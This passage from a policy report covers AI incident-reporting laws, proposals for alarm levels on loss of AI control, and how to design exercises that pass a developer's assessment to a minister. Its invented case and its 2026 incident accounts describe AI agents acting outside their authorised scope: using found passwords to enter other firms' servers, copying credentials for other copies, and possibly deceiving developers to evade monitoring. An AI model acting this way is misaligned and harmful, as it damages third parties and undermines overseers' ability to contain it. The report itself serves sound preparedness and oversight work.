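These reports go first to government offices rather than to the governor of California or any minister. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must review what developers send, but the law sets no deadline for this. The office or the state's attorney general may then forward a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. New York's office also decides for itself whether to forward a report, although the law suggests that it consider how severe the incident is and whether the danger continues. A developer could therefore report on time and the office could read the report promptly without the governor ever hearing of it, and neither would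 have broken the law.

Outsiders can learn little about whether these offices could challenge a developer's account. Cal OES lists its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which links to the reporting portal, under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Staff there presumably know how to investigate a break-in, but judging whether a model has deceived its developer takes different knowledge. New York placed its office inside a department that regulates financial services. Large developers can be charged for the office's costs, and that money could at least pay for specialists.

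Both offices will have some background to read before an emergency. Every three months by default, large developers must send them summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An analyst who has read the last two summaries could notice, for example, that a new incident contradicts the company's conclusions about its agents. The AI Office has stronger means of checking. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These powers help only if the office has people who can use them at short notice.

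New York's act also requires each large developer to file the names and contact details of three people, listed in order, who answer questions from the state or other government bodies, so officials will know whom to call. The act does not require the office to give developers a similar list, so a company writing at night may still be using a general address that no one is checking.

Exercise planners also have to check which reporting duty applies to the company taking part. California and New York can each accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least equivalent. In New York, a developer that uses the federal rule must send the state a copy of each report when it sends the original. California's law has no such condition, so Cal OES might learn of an incident only if a federal agency passed the report on. In the EU, the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents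 covers high-risk AI systems, which fall under Article 73 of the AI Act. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* points out that general-purpose models fall under Article 55, so an exercise for a developer of those models would test the wrong duty if it were based on the draft guidance.

### Proposals for alarm levels

These laws specify when a developer must notify an office, but they do not grade incidents into levels that prompt planned actions, as the nuclear emergency classes do. In 2025, Somani and colleagues found that developers' safety policies differed on how to escalate a risk, and that there was no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly.

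The lack of an agreed definition of loss of control makes a threshold harder to set. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for Apollo Research, compared definitions and found that they differ on whether people can regain control, how capable the system must be, and whether the problem is lost control or lost oversight. One definition they quote, from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, the agent in the invented case met that definition when it logged into the logistics firm's servers, but it may never meet the narrower definition used here.

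Stix and colleagues warn that loose definitions encourage false alarms, and propose three degrees of loss of control instead. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. To set the boundaries between these degrees, they rated 12 scenarios from the literature for severity and for how hard the harm is to interrupt, using economic impact as a proxy for both. The lower boundary is the level of economic damage at which US agencies treat an event as national.

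This scale would help officials talk about an incident without exaggerating. It is less useful as an alarm because responders learn about the economic damage late. At 2:10 a.m. the copied passwords count as a deviation, but they might be the start of something bounded. Stix and colleagues caution that the scale's boundaries are not exact.

Gruetzemacher builds his three severity classes around the response. Each class has two sets of measures, one for a system that deliberately works against human control and one for an accident, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to supervise.

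| Class | If the system works against its operators | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular targets, using other AI systems against it | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Shutting down parts of the network, denying it computing power, international coordination | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency limits on computing |
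| 2 | Shutting down power and production, with catastrophic side effects, to prevent something worse | Shutdowns in several countries, separating infrastructure across borders |

The measures for accidents take effect automatically and reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. The other measures require authorisation at the level of national security. A minister could see from the table why the class matters, because Class 0 means isolating a few machines and Class 2 means switching off the electricity.

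Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework because he argues that the response should work even when both are poor. An exercise planner therefore has to supply the observations that put an incident in a class. Responders also have to choose a column, but early on they may not know whether a system is working against them. The engineer cannot tell from the first log lines whether the agent took the passwords to avoid being stopped or because its task seemed to need them.

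His vocabulary could, however, prevent one misunderstanding. He distinguishes containment, which stops the system from operating freely but may leave it in existence, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. If responders relax containment too early, they have to start again. The developer in the invented case reported that the agent was "contained" when it had only stopped one run. An agreed definition would have obliged the company to say whether any other copy could still use the passwords.

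### An alarm based on the developer's own claims

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a reporting requirement that can apply before any harm occurs. Before releasing a model, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat, based on specific claims that are each backed by evidence. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled user without cybersecurity training to find and exploit weaknesses in realistic conditions. Any event that weakens a claim would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency immediately, at most 24 hours after discovering it.

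Suppose the case for the agent had included the claim that it uses only accounts it was given. The login at 2:10 a.m. contradicts that claim, so the engineer would need only the list of claims and would not have to judge whether the passwords are dangerous. Ortega took the idea of counting near misses from the incident rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms.

Besides reading the report, the agency could coordinate an emergency containment, examine the model to find the cause, and require every relevant developer to correct the same weakness. Unlike the two state laws, this arrangement would give a government body a reason to employ people who can interpret what it receives.

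The proposal depends heavily on who writes the claims. A developer that promises little will have few incidents to report, and one that makes many detailed claims may have to report trivial events. Someone outside the company would have to approve the case before release. The proposal also covers only models already available to the public, so it would not apply to a model that escapes from a test before its release. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases earlier.

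Zhang and colleagues describe guidelines that a Chinese national standards committee, TC260, issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort security incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. They follow the phases of China's general emergency law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. The structure would therefore be familiar to a ministry that already handles floods this way.

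Zhang and colleagues observe that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. For catastrophic risks, they recommend thresholds based on what a model can do. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a voluntary framework of this kind in July 2025. When a model approaches a "yellow line" in tests, the developer adds protection and oversight. Reaching a "red line" can stop further development or release. Such thresholds can give a warning before an incident, but they do not help a night-shift engineer whose model passed its tests months ago. Zhang and colleagues focus on prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

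Mengesha proposes that the parties exchange if-then plans, so that each knows in advance what the other will do if a given condition arises. In the invented case, the company might have written that it would close the service if more than one copy of an agent held stolen passwords, and the agency might have written that it would order a closure if the company had not acted within two hours. Either side could then have noticed that the company was waiting for an order while the agency was waiting for the company to act.

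Applied to the invented case, the rules and proposals give very different answers.

| Rule or proposal | Does the agent's break-in trigger it? | Latest time for the first report, if the company discovers it at 2:10 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if the agent also deceived the developer in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk | 15 days later, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
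| RAISE Act | On the same condition | 72 hours later, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days later |
| Ortega's regime | Yes, if it weakens a claim in the national security case | 2:10 a.m. the next day |
| Stix and colleagues' degrees | As a deviation, for now | None set |
| Gruetzemacher's classes | Only if stopping the remaining copies would be extremely costly | None set |

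Even the 24-hour limit expires 18 hours after the minister's decision, so a company could obey every rule in the table and still give the minister no warning before the decision. An exercise that measures only legal compliance would miss this failure. The organisers therefore need to set their own, shorter deadline based on when the decision is due.

### Early reports with false alarms, or late reports with better evidence

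A developer that reports an incident within an hour will often be wrong about what happened. If it first spends two weeks reading its logs, its report will usually be right but will come too late for officials to do much about the early stages of the incident. How early developers should report depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed warning.

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *B* the harm that acting now would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of acting if it is not. Acting now is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when

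*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If a needless call to the government costs $10,000 in staff time and a justified one prevents $990,000 of harm, the company should call whenever the probability of further break-ins is above 1%. If closing the service needlessly costs $1 million in cancelled operations and a justified closure prevents $4 million of harm, the threshold for closing is 20%. The engineers in the invented case put the probability at 10%. On these invented figures, they should wake the duty officer at once, and the minister would be right to leave the service running.

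The company therefore needs two thresholds, a low one for telling the government and a higher one for disruptive action. If a single alarm triggers both, engineers will hesitate to raise it. They will also hesitate if officials treat every notification as a recommendation to shut something down. On the Friday of the Three Mile Island accident, the mistaken advice to evacuate was dangerous because the county was already preparing to act on it. A message that radiation readings were high and that staff were checking them would have done little harm.

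Each false alarm also does more harm as the number of them grows. Suppose a developer's monitoring flags 200 suspicious events a year, two of them real. If the developer reports all 200, officials will find that 99 in 100 come to nothing and may stop reading carefully. If a second engineer's quick check removes 180 of the harmless ones, the government receives 20 reports, one in ten of them serious. A much stricter filter might leave two reports and lose one of the real incidents. The second engineer's check is worth an hour's delay, but a two-week investigation would have to improve the decision a great deal to justify the wait, and officials have often decided by then.

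Some legal provisions make early reporting less risky for companies. Zhang and colleagues note that, under the EU code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Both also ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A company that reports a suspicion, describes it as one, and turns out to be wrong should therefore have a defence.

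Late reports are still useful to an agency that wants to know why an agent evaded its controls and whether other companies' agents could do the same, because it needs the root cause and can wait for it. The laws are better suited to this purpose than to emergencies. New York's legislators wrote that timely reporting lets the government "monitor effectively", while California's also expect it to help the government respond. Fifteen days is a reasonable time to wait for a first explanation, but officials need a first warning much sooner. The EU's sequence of an initial report, updates and a final report could provide both the warning and the explanation, if the first report came within hours and officials accepted that it would contain mistakes.

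### The 2026 incidents as an unplanned test

By the summer of 2026, SB 53 was in force but the RAISE Act was not. The EU's duties had applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

A notification record needs at least four dates: when the event happened, when someone detected it, when the government was told, and when officials acted. The access to the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, took place on 18 June 2026, and the government was told on 10 September, 84 days later. This delay is far longer than any of the deadlines, but it does not settle whether anyone broke a rule, because the legal deadlines run from discovery. The time before a developer detected the access has to be separated from the time it took to report it.

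The table below gives the latest date, counting back from 10 September, on which a developer could have discovered the access and still reported it on time, if the rule had covered the incident and named the Australian government as the recipient.

| Deadline | Latest discovery date | Days the access could have gone undetected |
|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 26 August | 69 |
| EU, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 5 September | 79 |
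| New York, 72 hours | 7 September | 81 |
| Ortega's proposal, 24 hours | 9 September | 83 |

If a developer had instead discovered the access the next day, 19 June, California's deadline would have passed on 4 July, and the notification would have come 68 days late. The 84-day gap could therefore mean that weak monitoring missed the access until shortly before the notification, or that the developer detected it quickly and waited nearly three months to report it. A stricter deadline would shorten the delay in the second case but would not help a developer detect an intrusion sooner.

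None of the three sets of rules would have required the developer to send the report to Canberra. California and New York require reports to their own offices, except in the urgent cases, and EU reports go to the AI Office. Access to a government portal also falls outside the two states' definition unless it leads to death, injury or catastrophic damage, or involves a model that deceives its developer in the way the laws describe. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits better, but someone would still have to pass the report from the AI Office to the country whose system was affected. An alarm plan for a service with users worldwide needs to require the developer to tell the affected government directly as well.

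In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI were involved in a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In such an incident, the affected company can see an intrusion without knowing who is behind it, and the developer can see its agents' actions but may not realise that they have reached someone else's systems. Each has only part of an assessment until they compare evidence. Whether OpenAI was late under any rule depends on when its staff had enough information to connect the breach with their own agents, so an evaluator has to record that date separately from the date Hugging Face noticed the intrusion.

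Under SB 53, the breach alone would not have been reportable. OpenAI would have had to report if its agents had deceived the company to evade its monitoring in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, which could lead to disputes about a test's purpose. The EU code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach would be the closest fit, if the code covered the model. Ortega's 24-hour deadline would have applied only to a model already available to the public.

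Hugging Face could have used California's portal too, since the law lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident. But Cal OES must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public, even though a victim's report could be the only early warning when a developer has not noticed what its agents are doing.

In the breaches that occurred during evaluations by an outside contractor, the contractor may have seen the problem first and would then have had to tell the developer before the developer could tell the government. SB 53 requires the developer to report an incident within fifteen days of discovering it. If a contractor notices a breach on Monday and tells the developer on Friday, the developer could reasonably count the fifteen days from Friday. The reporting duty covers models that outsiders are evaluating, because it applies to all of a developer's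 frontier models, released or not.

The EU code deals with this link more directly. According to the Future of Life Institute, its signatories must give users, other companies and third parties a clear way to report incidents to them, and must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases. A contractor would then at least know where to report an incident. The code's deadline still starts when the developer itself becomes aware of the incident, so the contract has to set how long a contractor may take to report it.

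### Warning another government

The incident channel between the United States and China matters most in a situation like RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, where the players could not tell whether China or a rogue AI was to blame. But in such a situation, one government could see the other's warning as an excuse for an attack already under way.

A channel carries such a warning only if both governments agree on what should trigger it. At present, TC260's guidelines use four severity levels for incidents at generative AI services, while the American state laws use a single definition based largely on deaths, injuries and property damage. An American duty officer who received a message naming a Chinese severity level would learn little about whether to isolate a data centre. Exchanging if-then plans could help more than a shared scale, because each government would know in advance which measures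 the other would take to contain an agent and would be less likely to mistake them for preparations for war.

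## Designing an exercise that tests the link between developer and government

An exercise can test the link between a developer and the government only if the technical assessment could fail to reach the decision-maker. The organisers should therefore give the decisive technical fact only to the people who would see it first in a real emergency. Those people then have to pass it through the normal channels to the real duty officer and the decision-maker's real office, without help from the organisers.

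In the invented case, the decisive fact is that other copies of the agent may hold the stolen passwords. A minister who doesn't know this will think the incident ended when the engineer stopped the run. In an exercise, the fact would appear as a few lines in a log on the engineer's screen. If the minister can explain it at eight o'clock, it was passed on successfully at every step from the engineer to the minister. If not, the evaluators can trace it to the last person who had it.

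Two official guides explain how to plan such an exercise. FEMA's manual, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)*, covers any kind of emergency. The IAEA's *Preparation, Conduct and Evaluation of Exercises to Test Preparedness* (2005, since revised) covers nuclear and radiological emergencies and has more practical advice about the day of the exercise. Both guides recommend settling the objectives before writing the scenario.

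A large exercise takes six to twelve months to prepare, by the IAEA's estimate. Its sample timetable needs little change for AI.

| Time left | Step in the IAEA's guidance | What it involves here |
|---|---|---|
| Over 6 months | Form a committee; agree objectives, scope and constraints | The developer, the technical institute, the agency and the minister's office each name a planner who will not play |
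| 6 months | Start on the scenario and its data | Engineers outside the incident team begin making the logs |
| 5 months | Have specialists who will not play check the scenario | They look for errors that would show a player the logs are invented |
| 2 to 3 months | Hold drills and tabletop exercises; name controllers and evaluators | Staff practise the notification form; evaluators apply for any clearances they need |
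| 1 month | Finish the scenario and the controllers' guide | Controllers rehearse without the players |
| 2 weeks | Send out the players' guide | It gives rules and safety instructions, and nothing about the scenario |
| 1 week | Hold the final meeting; test the telephone numbers | Planners make no more large changes |
| 2 days | Train controllers and evaluators | Each learns which facts the players at their post may have |

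Late changes are risky because the parts of a scenario depend on each other. If a planner moves the agent's first login by an hour, every later log entry may need a new time.

### Objectives and type

The IAEA advises planners, who often try to test everything at once, to choose a few objectives so that the organisations can act on what they learn. It prefers objectives in areas that were weak before. Under the HSEEP manual, an objective should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In its example, the staff of an imaginary city must send out a public alert within 15 minutes of hearing about a chemical spill.

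That example has a weakness, because the staff could meet the target with an alert that nobody understands. An exercise on the link to government therefore needs at least one objective about what the decision-maker knows. Three would be enough for the invented case:

- The developer's first warning reaches the institute's duty officer within an hour of the log lines appearing on the engineer's screen.
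- Before deciding, the minister can explain what the engineers know about the other copies of the agent, and what they don't.
- If the engineers correct their assessment, the correction reaches the minister within 45 minutes.

The legal reporting deadlines are too long for the exercise, so the organisers set their own by working backwards from the decision. If the minister decides at 8:00, the minister's office might need the agency's paper by 7:15. The agency needs 75 minutes to write it, so the institute has to give its view by 6:00. If the institute gets an hour and a half to question the developer's account, the developer has to send its full assessment by 4:30. The first warning has to come well before that, because the institute must wake the people who will read the assessment.

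If there is no written plan for who calls whom, the organisers should first hold a tabletop exercise to draft one. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked plans and playbooks for AI incidents third among the most cost-effective security priorities. Once a plan exists, a tabletop exercise can't test the link between developer and government, because nobody has to send a message. The IAEA warns that if the organisers simulate one side, the exercise reveals little about the connection between the two, which is often the weakest part of a response.

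The remaining option is a full-scale exercise, which can be much smaller than those held for nuclear emergencies. The US National Nuclear Security Administration's Cobalt Magnet exercise of March 2025 took 18 months and 12 planning conferences to prepare, and more than 3,000 people from over 70 agencies took part (NNSA, 2025). NNSS's *NEST leads full-scale nuclear power plant exercise* describes survey aircraft and dozens of field teams collecting simulated measurements around a fictitious plant. An AI exercise that tests only the link between developer and government could cover the path from the night shift to the minister with about thirty players. It can leave out recovery, public information and most of the government, provided that everyone who handles the assessment is someone who would do so in a real incident.

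The drills in the timetable also make participants perform better in the exercise than they would on an ordinary night. The IAEA says organisers may skip them if they want an unbiased picture of current preparedness. For a new plan, the training is probably more useful than the unbiased picture, but organisers should skip the drills when judging an established plan.

### Who plays

The players should be the people who would handle the assessment that night: the engineer on shift, the incident team, the company's on-call lawyer, the institute's duty officer, the agency's staff and the minister's private office. Each organisation signs what the HSEEP manual calls an extent-of-play agreement, which records who will take part and to what extent. Government departments need plenty of notice to agree to this.

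Getting the minister to take part is the hardest step. Ministers have little time, and a leaked story about a minister who misunderstood an AI briefing could end the exercise programme. A retired minister or senior official is easier to book and has less to fear from a mistake. But a stand-in who knows the subject may understand a summary that would confuse the minister, and the private office may not treat a stand-in's time as scarce. If the minister refuses, the best substitute is whoever would decide in the minister's absence, because that person sometimes makes the real decision. A minister who agrees needs to set aside about forty minutes for a briefing and decision at eight, and for a second conversation if the assessment changes.

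Controllers can play the logistics firm, the hospitals and the press from a simulation cell, a room from which they call and write to the players. *Exercise Plan*, a template for the US programme, gives these simulators some freedom, but they work under a controller and follow instructions in the script. The IAEA warns against "overplay", in which simulators put unrealistic pressure on players because it is only an exercise. Players receive a list of special phone numbers for the simulated organisations. That list should omit the institute's number, because finding it at night is part of the test.

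One company is enough for a first exercise. The evaluators can follow a single assessment, and the company does not have to reveal its weaknesses to a competitor. An exercise with several companies can test other things, such as whether the institute copes with conflicting reports or warns one developer about a flaw found at another. But competitors will be reluctant to share a scenario based on how their own systems fail, and more messages make it harder to trace where a fact came from. A government could run the exercise with one company at a time, changing the details so that the second cannot learn the answers from the first, and hold a joint exercise later.

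### Announced or unannounced

If everyone knows the date, the right people will be awake and the rota will probably include the best engineer. A completely unannounced exercise tests whether anyone answers the telephone at night, but it may stall as soon as one person is absent, and it is hard to fit into a minister's diary. The IAEA recommends telling staff that an exercise is coming but keeping at least the start time secret. Night starts are practical even for very large exercises. PreventionWeb describes an IAEA exercise, simulating an accident in Hungary, that began at 4:30 a.m. and ran for 36 hours.

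For the AI exercise, the organisers could announce a two-week window and start on one night within it. To keep the minister free on the right morning without revealing which one it is, a diary secretary who plays no other part could hold a slot on four mornings and release the three that aren't needed. Controllers should also let the shift work normally for a while before the first inject, since an alarm in the first minute would make it obvious that the exercise had started.

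### Finding a scenario through hazard analysis

The scenario has to be technically convincing, so the developer's own engineers must help write it. The HSEEP manual calls planners who know the scenario "trusted agents" and allows them to play as well if staff are short, provided they keep the scenario secret. The IAEA forbids such planners from playing. The IAEA's rule is better here, because the exercise can't test whether an engineer would have found the shared passwords if she already knows about them.

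The HSEEP manual also tells planners to consult senior leaders throughout. If the minister is a player, planners can agree the exercise's purpose and time window with the minister, and clear the scenario with a senior official who will not play.

Hazard analysis can supply scenarios that planners would not have thought of. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies to AI a method that engineers use in aviation, railways and other hazardous industries. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, then diagram who or what can give orders to whom and what information comes back. For each order, they ask whether it could cause harm if it were never given, given wrongly, given at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence, or kept in force for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out how each of these failures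 could happen.

Mylius demonstrates the method on an AI agent working inside a company. In one resulting scenario, the security team detects the agent trying to send out secret code but delays the shutdown because of commercial pressure to finish urgent research. The team lacks the authority to insist, and persuades itself that closer monitoring will be enough. An exercise could use this scenario as it stands. The demonstration covers only the company, but Mylius suggests extending the analysis to senior leaders and regulators, and passing the resulting scenarios to governments for their exercises.

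Applied to the minister's order in the invented case, the same questions give four starting points.

| What goes wrong with the order | In the invented case | How a lost assessment could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Other copies use the passwords while the service runs on | The warning sits unread |
| It does harm | The minister closes everything, although cutting the agents' outside connections would have been enough | The engineers' narrower option drops out of the summary |
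| It comes at the wrong time | A second break-in happens before the order | A lawyer holds the message back |
| It lasts the wrong time | The minister lifts it before the logistics firm has changed its passwords | The minister takes "contained" to mean "over" |

The analysis identifies possible failures but not which ones are likely. It also gives the government a list of a company's weak points, which the company may not want to share. The planners can apply the pattern of a failure to an invented product instead.

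Next, the planners write down what is really happening in the scenario, hour by hour. The HSEEP manual calls this document the ground truth and lists all participants as its readers, but in this exercise only planners, controllers and evaluators should see it. The planners use it to derive the key events, which must happen for the exercise to meet its objectives, and they allow enough time after each one. It would be unfair to blame the developer for a minister being uninformed at 8:00 if the log lines appeared at 7:30.

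Players may also solve the problem too soon. The IAEA warns that a clever crew in a reactor simulator can repair the fault and end the emergency. In the AI scenario, the stolen passwords belong to the logistics firm, so the developer cannot cancel them itself. If the players find another way out, the controllers should acknowledge it and explain why the exercise will assume it failed.

The exercise should also run in real time. The IAEA says it is a mistake to shorten the work of field teams, because the people waiting for measurements need to experience the delay. In an AI incident, the comparable delay comes from searching an agent's logs. If a search takes two hours, officials should wait two hours for the answer.

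### Injects that strain the five steps

Six injects put most of the pressure on the assessment.

| Inject | How controllers set it up | What it strains | A good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous logs | The log shows that other copies could read the passwords, but not whether they did | Producing an assessment | The engineer reports the fact and the doubt together |
| Two experts who disagree | Two engineers receive different extracts, each of which suggests a different cause | Producing and understanding it | One assessment gives both views and the evidence that would decide between them |
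| A lawyer who delays the message | The company's lawyer receives a customer contract that restricts disclosure | Sending it | A short warning goes out while the lawyer reviews the rest |
| An expert without clearance | Officials receive a secret report that the engineer may not see | Understanding it | They ask her a useful question without revealing the report |
| A third party who reports first | The logistics firm reports a break-in by criminals | Receiving and using it | Officials connect the two reports before drafting an order |
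| A first assessment that proves wrong | New logs arrive after the minister's decision | All five steps, for the correction | The correction travels as fast as the original |

Organisers can learn more by giving the real lawyer a real reason to hesitate than by scripting the difficulty, for example by having a controller play a lawyer who refuses for ninety minutes. A scripted refusal shows whether the incident team knows how to escalate past the lawyer. The real lawyer, however, may clear the warning in five minutes, in which case the company has learned that this part works. The two engineers should likewise disagree because of what they have read, not because a controller told them to.

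The clearance inject resembles the situation of the shuttle managers who did not know what military cameras could do. The security priorities Gekker and colleagues describe include sharing classified intelligence with AI laboratories and vetting staff for sensitive work. Until governments do both, the person who best understands the agent will often be excluded from officials' discussions about it.

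Surprises late in an exercise test whether people can abandon their first account of what is happening. On the third day of Cobalt Magnet, NNSA had the imaginary plant release a second plume in the opposite direction to the first. A corrected assessment tests the same ability, but is harder to handle because somebody has to admit the earlier assessment was wrong.

Controllers should deliver each inject in the form it would take in a real incident, such as a log entry on a screen or a telephone call. They should also make players earn information, as the IAEA puts it. If the engineer never opens the second log, nobody should show it to her.

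Planting a detail that only one source has helps show where officials got their information. Suppose the engineer's log lists eleven stolen passwords, while the logistics firm knows of one misused account. If the minister's paper mentions eleven stolen passwords, the information came from the developer, even if others passed it on.

### Controllers, secrets and live systems

Controllers and evaluators should be different people if there are enough staff, because each role is a full-time job. Only the lead controller may depart from the script, and nobody may give the players hints, as in nuclear exercises.

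Every message and call has to begin with a word such as "EXERCISE". The IAEA describes a national exercise in which one organisation did not know that the minister's office was not taking part. It sent the office regular updates, at first without the marking, and the office began a real emergency response. In an exercise about an AI service, an unmarked message could lead a hospital to cancel operations or a shareholder to sell. Marking unavoidably makes a safe exercise somewhat less realistic, because a duty officer may take an exercise message less seriously than a real one, or more seriously because evaluators are watching.

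The exercise needs a separate phrase to signal that something real has happened and play must stop. The developer and the institute also need a second person on duty to watch for real alarms, because the engineer in the exercise will be watching simulated ones.

Nothing in the exercise should touch a live system. The engineer works on a copy of her usual console, her command to stop the agent goes to the controllers, and the passwords don't work on any real system. The planners can make realistically cluttered logs by running an agent in an isolated environment and editing the record. If the developer uses automated tools or AI agents to respond to security messages, the organisers must exclude the exercise traffic from them, since a tool may not recognise the exercise marking and could suspend real accounts. The organisers should also agree a test address with any official reporting office,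 because sending an invented incident through the official portal might break the state bans on false statements.

Using an invented model protects most trade secrets, but evaluators will still see how the company's incident team works. The company can insist that evaluators at its offices sign confidentiality agreements, take no copies of logs and let it check their notes for secrets. It should not be able to use secrecy as a reason to remove a failure from the notes. The written agreement can also settle whether a regulator may use the exercise as evidence against the company. Unless the agreement rules this out, the company's lawyers will probably attend every call.

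The secret report should also be invented, and officials should handle it as they would a real one. Planners need to know early which controllers and evaluators require clearances, because those at the agency must watch the conversation that the engineer is kept out of. Planners can tell journalists beforehand that an exercise will take place and why, but not what it is about.

### An eight-hour example

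The following illustrative exercise runs from 2:00 to 10:00 a.m. and uses the invented case, in which an agent acts outside its authorised scope.

In the exercise's ground truth, an agent planning deliveries for a customer has used a password it found to enter a logistics firm's servers. It found eleven more passwords there and copied them into a file that other copies of the agent can read. The engineer's command stops only the first copy. At 4:50 a second copy uses one of the passwords to enter the systems of a company that supplies hospitals. The engineers cannot see this until 8:40, because one data centre delivers its logs late.

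| Time | Inject or deadline | Recipient | Expected action | What evaluators watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10 | Log lines show the agent on the logistics firm's servers | Engineer on shift | Stops the run and calls the incident team | Whether she sees that the agent has left its authorised scope |
| 2:25 | A second log shows the eleven passwords in the shared file | Engineer, if she opens it | Reports that other copies may have them | Her exact words about how sure she is |
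| 2:45 | A customer contract restricts disclosure | Company lawyer | Clears a short warning without the customer's name | Who can overrule the lawyer, and whether anyone tries |
| 3:10 | *First warning due* | Institute's duty officer | Confirms receipt and wakes a specialist | When the message was sent, opened and answered |
| 3:45 | One extract suggests that the task led the agent to the passwords; another suggests that it was avoiding monitoring | Two engineers, separately | Write one assessment with both explanations | Whether the disagreement survives the editing |
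| 4:15 | The logistics firm reports criminals using one of its accounts | Agency's duty line | Asks the institute about related reports | How long it takes anyone to connect the two |
| 4:30 | *Full assessment due* | Institute | Questions the developer's account | Whether it asks what "stopped" covers |
| 5:15 | A secret report says that criminals are selling the firm's passwords | Cleared agency staff | Ask the engineers whether passwords could have left the service | Whether the question reaches the right engineer, and the answer comes back |
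| 6:00 | *Institute's view due* | Agency | Begins the minister's paper | What the agency changes or omits |
| 6:30 | Forty hospitals say that a closure would cancel the morning's operations | Agency | Adds the option of cutting only the agents' outside connections | Whether the engineers get to check that this would work |
| 7:15 | *Paper due* | Minister's office | Reads it and prepares questions | Whether the doubt about other copies is still there |
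| 7:50 | Briefing, with a decision due at 8:00 | Minister | Closes the service, restricts it or leaves it running, and signs an exercise order | What the minister believes about the other copies |
| 8:40 | The late logs show the second break-in | Engineer on shift | Corrects the assessment at once | Whether anyone hesitates to admit the mistake |
| 9:25 | *Correction due* | Minister | Keeps, changes or lifts the order | Who decided to interrupt the minister, or not to |
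| 10:00 | The lead controller ends the exercise | Everyone | Confirms having stopped | Whether anyone is still playing |

The last row is there because, according to the IAEA, some organisations in past exercises did not hear that the exercise had ended and carried on for several hours.

If the engineer has called nobody by 3:15, the incident team receives an invented automatic alert so that the rest of the company has something to do, and the evaluator records that the first step failed. The logistics firm's call at 4:15 gives the government something to act on, even if the developer sends nothing all night. After that, the controllers stop helping. If no assessment has arrived by 7:50, the minister decides based only on the logistics firm's report, as would happen in reality.

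The late logs matter whatever the minister has ordered. If the service is running, the minister has to reconsider that decision. If it is closed, the supplier still needs a warning about the earlier break-in, and the minister has to reconsider when it would be safe to reopen. The day shift has probably taken over by then, so even without scripting it, the engineer who discovers the mistake may not be the one who wrote the assessment containing it.

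An organiser with less time could leave out the secret report and the disagreement between the engineers. The late correction should stay, because it is the only inject that tests the path a second time, when everyone is tired and thinks the decision has already been made.

### How designs go wrong

Putting everyone in one room turns the exercise back into a tabletop one. It is the easiest mistake to make, because it saves money and the players enjoy it. If the budget allows for only one building, the organisers can still put each organisation in its own room, with only the telephones and messages it would normally have.

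When the people being tested write the scenario, they tend to choose an incident they have prepared for. A scenario written by someone else may still leak. The IAEA tells evaluators to look for signs of this, such as reports that are too neat to have been written in a rush, equipment that is already switched on, and players who anticipate events. In an AI exercise, a polished assessment at 2:40 would be a sign of a leak.

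If organisers seat an expert next to the minister to spare a senior person embarrassment, the expert ends up explaining what the assessment should have made clear, as in RAND's exercises. Some ministers do have a scientific adviser close at hand. That adviser should take part, but with only the information they would have at that point in a real incident.

An otherwise well-designed exercise can also fail because the minister has nothing to decide. If officials give their briefing and the minister only thanks them, no one can tell whether the assessment arrived in time or made any difference. The minister should have to choose by a fixed time between options that each have drawbacks, and sign the decision.

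## Scoring whether the assessment arrived, was understood and was used

A signed order doesn't show whether the engineers' assessment influenced the minister's decision, so evaluators need a separate measure for each of the five steps. Planners should write the targets and the marking key before the exercise, when nobody knows yet who will do badly.

### A measure for each step

To judge whether the developer produced an assessment, evaluators measure time and accuracy. They measure the time from when the log lines appear on the engineer's screen to when someone first writes down what they think is happening. For accuracy, they compare that text with the part of the scenario's ground truth that the engineers could have known at that hour. In the eight-hour example, no other copy of the agent has used a password by 3:00. An accurate assessment at that time says that other copies can read the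 file and that nobody knows whether they have done so. An engineer who reports further break-ins at 3:00 is wrong, even though one happens at 4:50. Evaluators have to count false statements against the team, because otherwise it could score well by listing every possibility.

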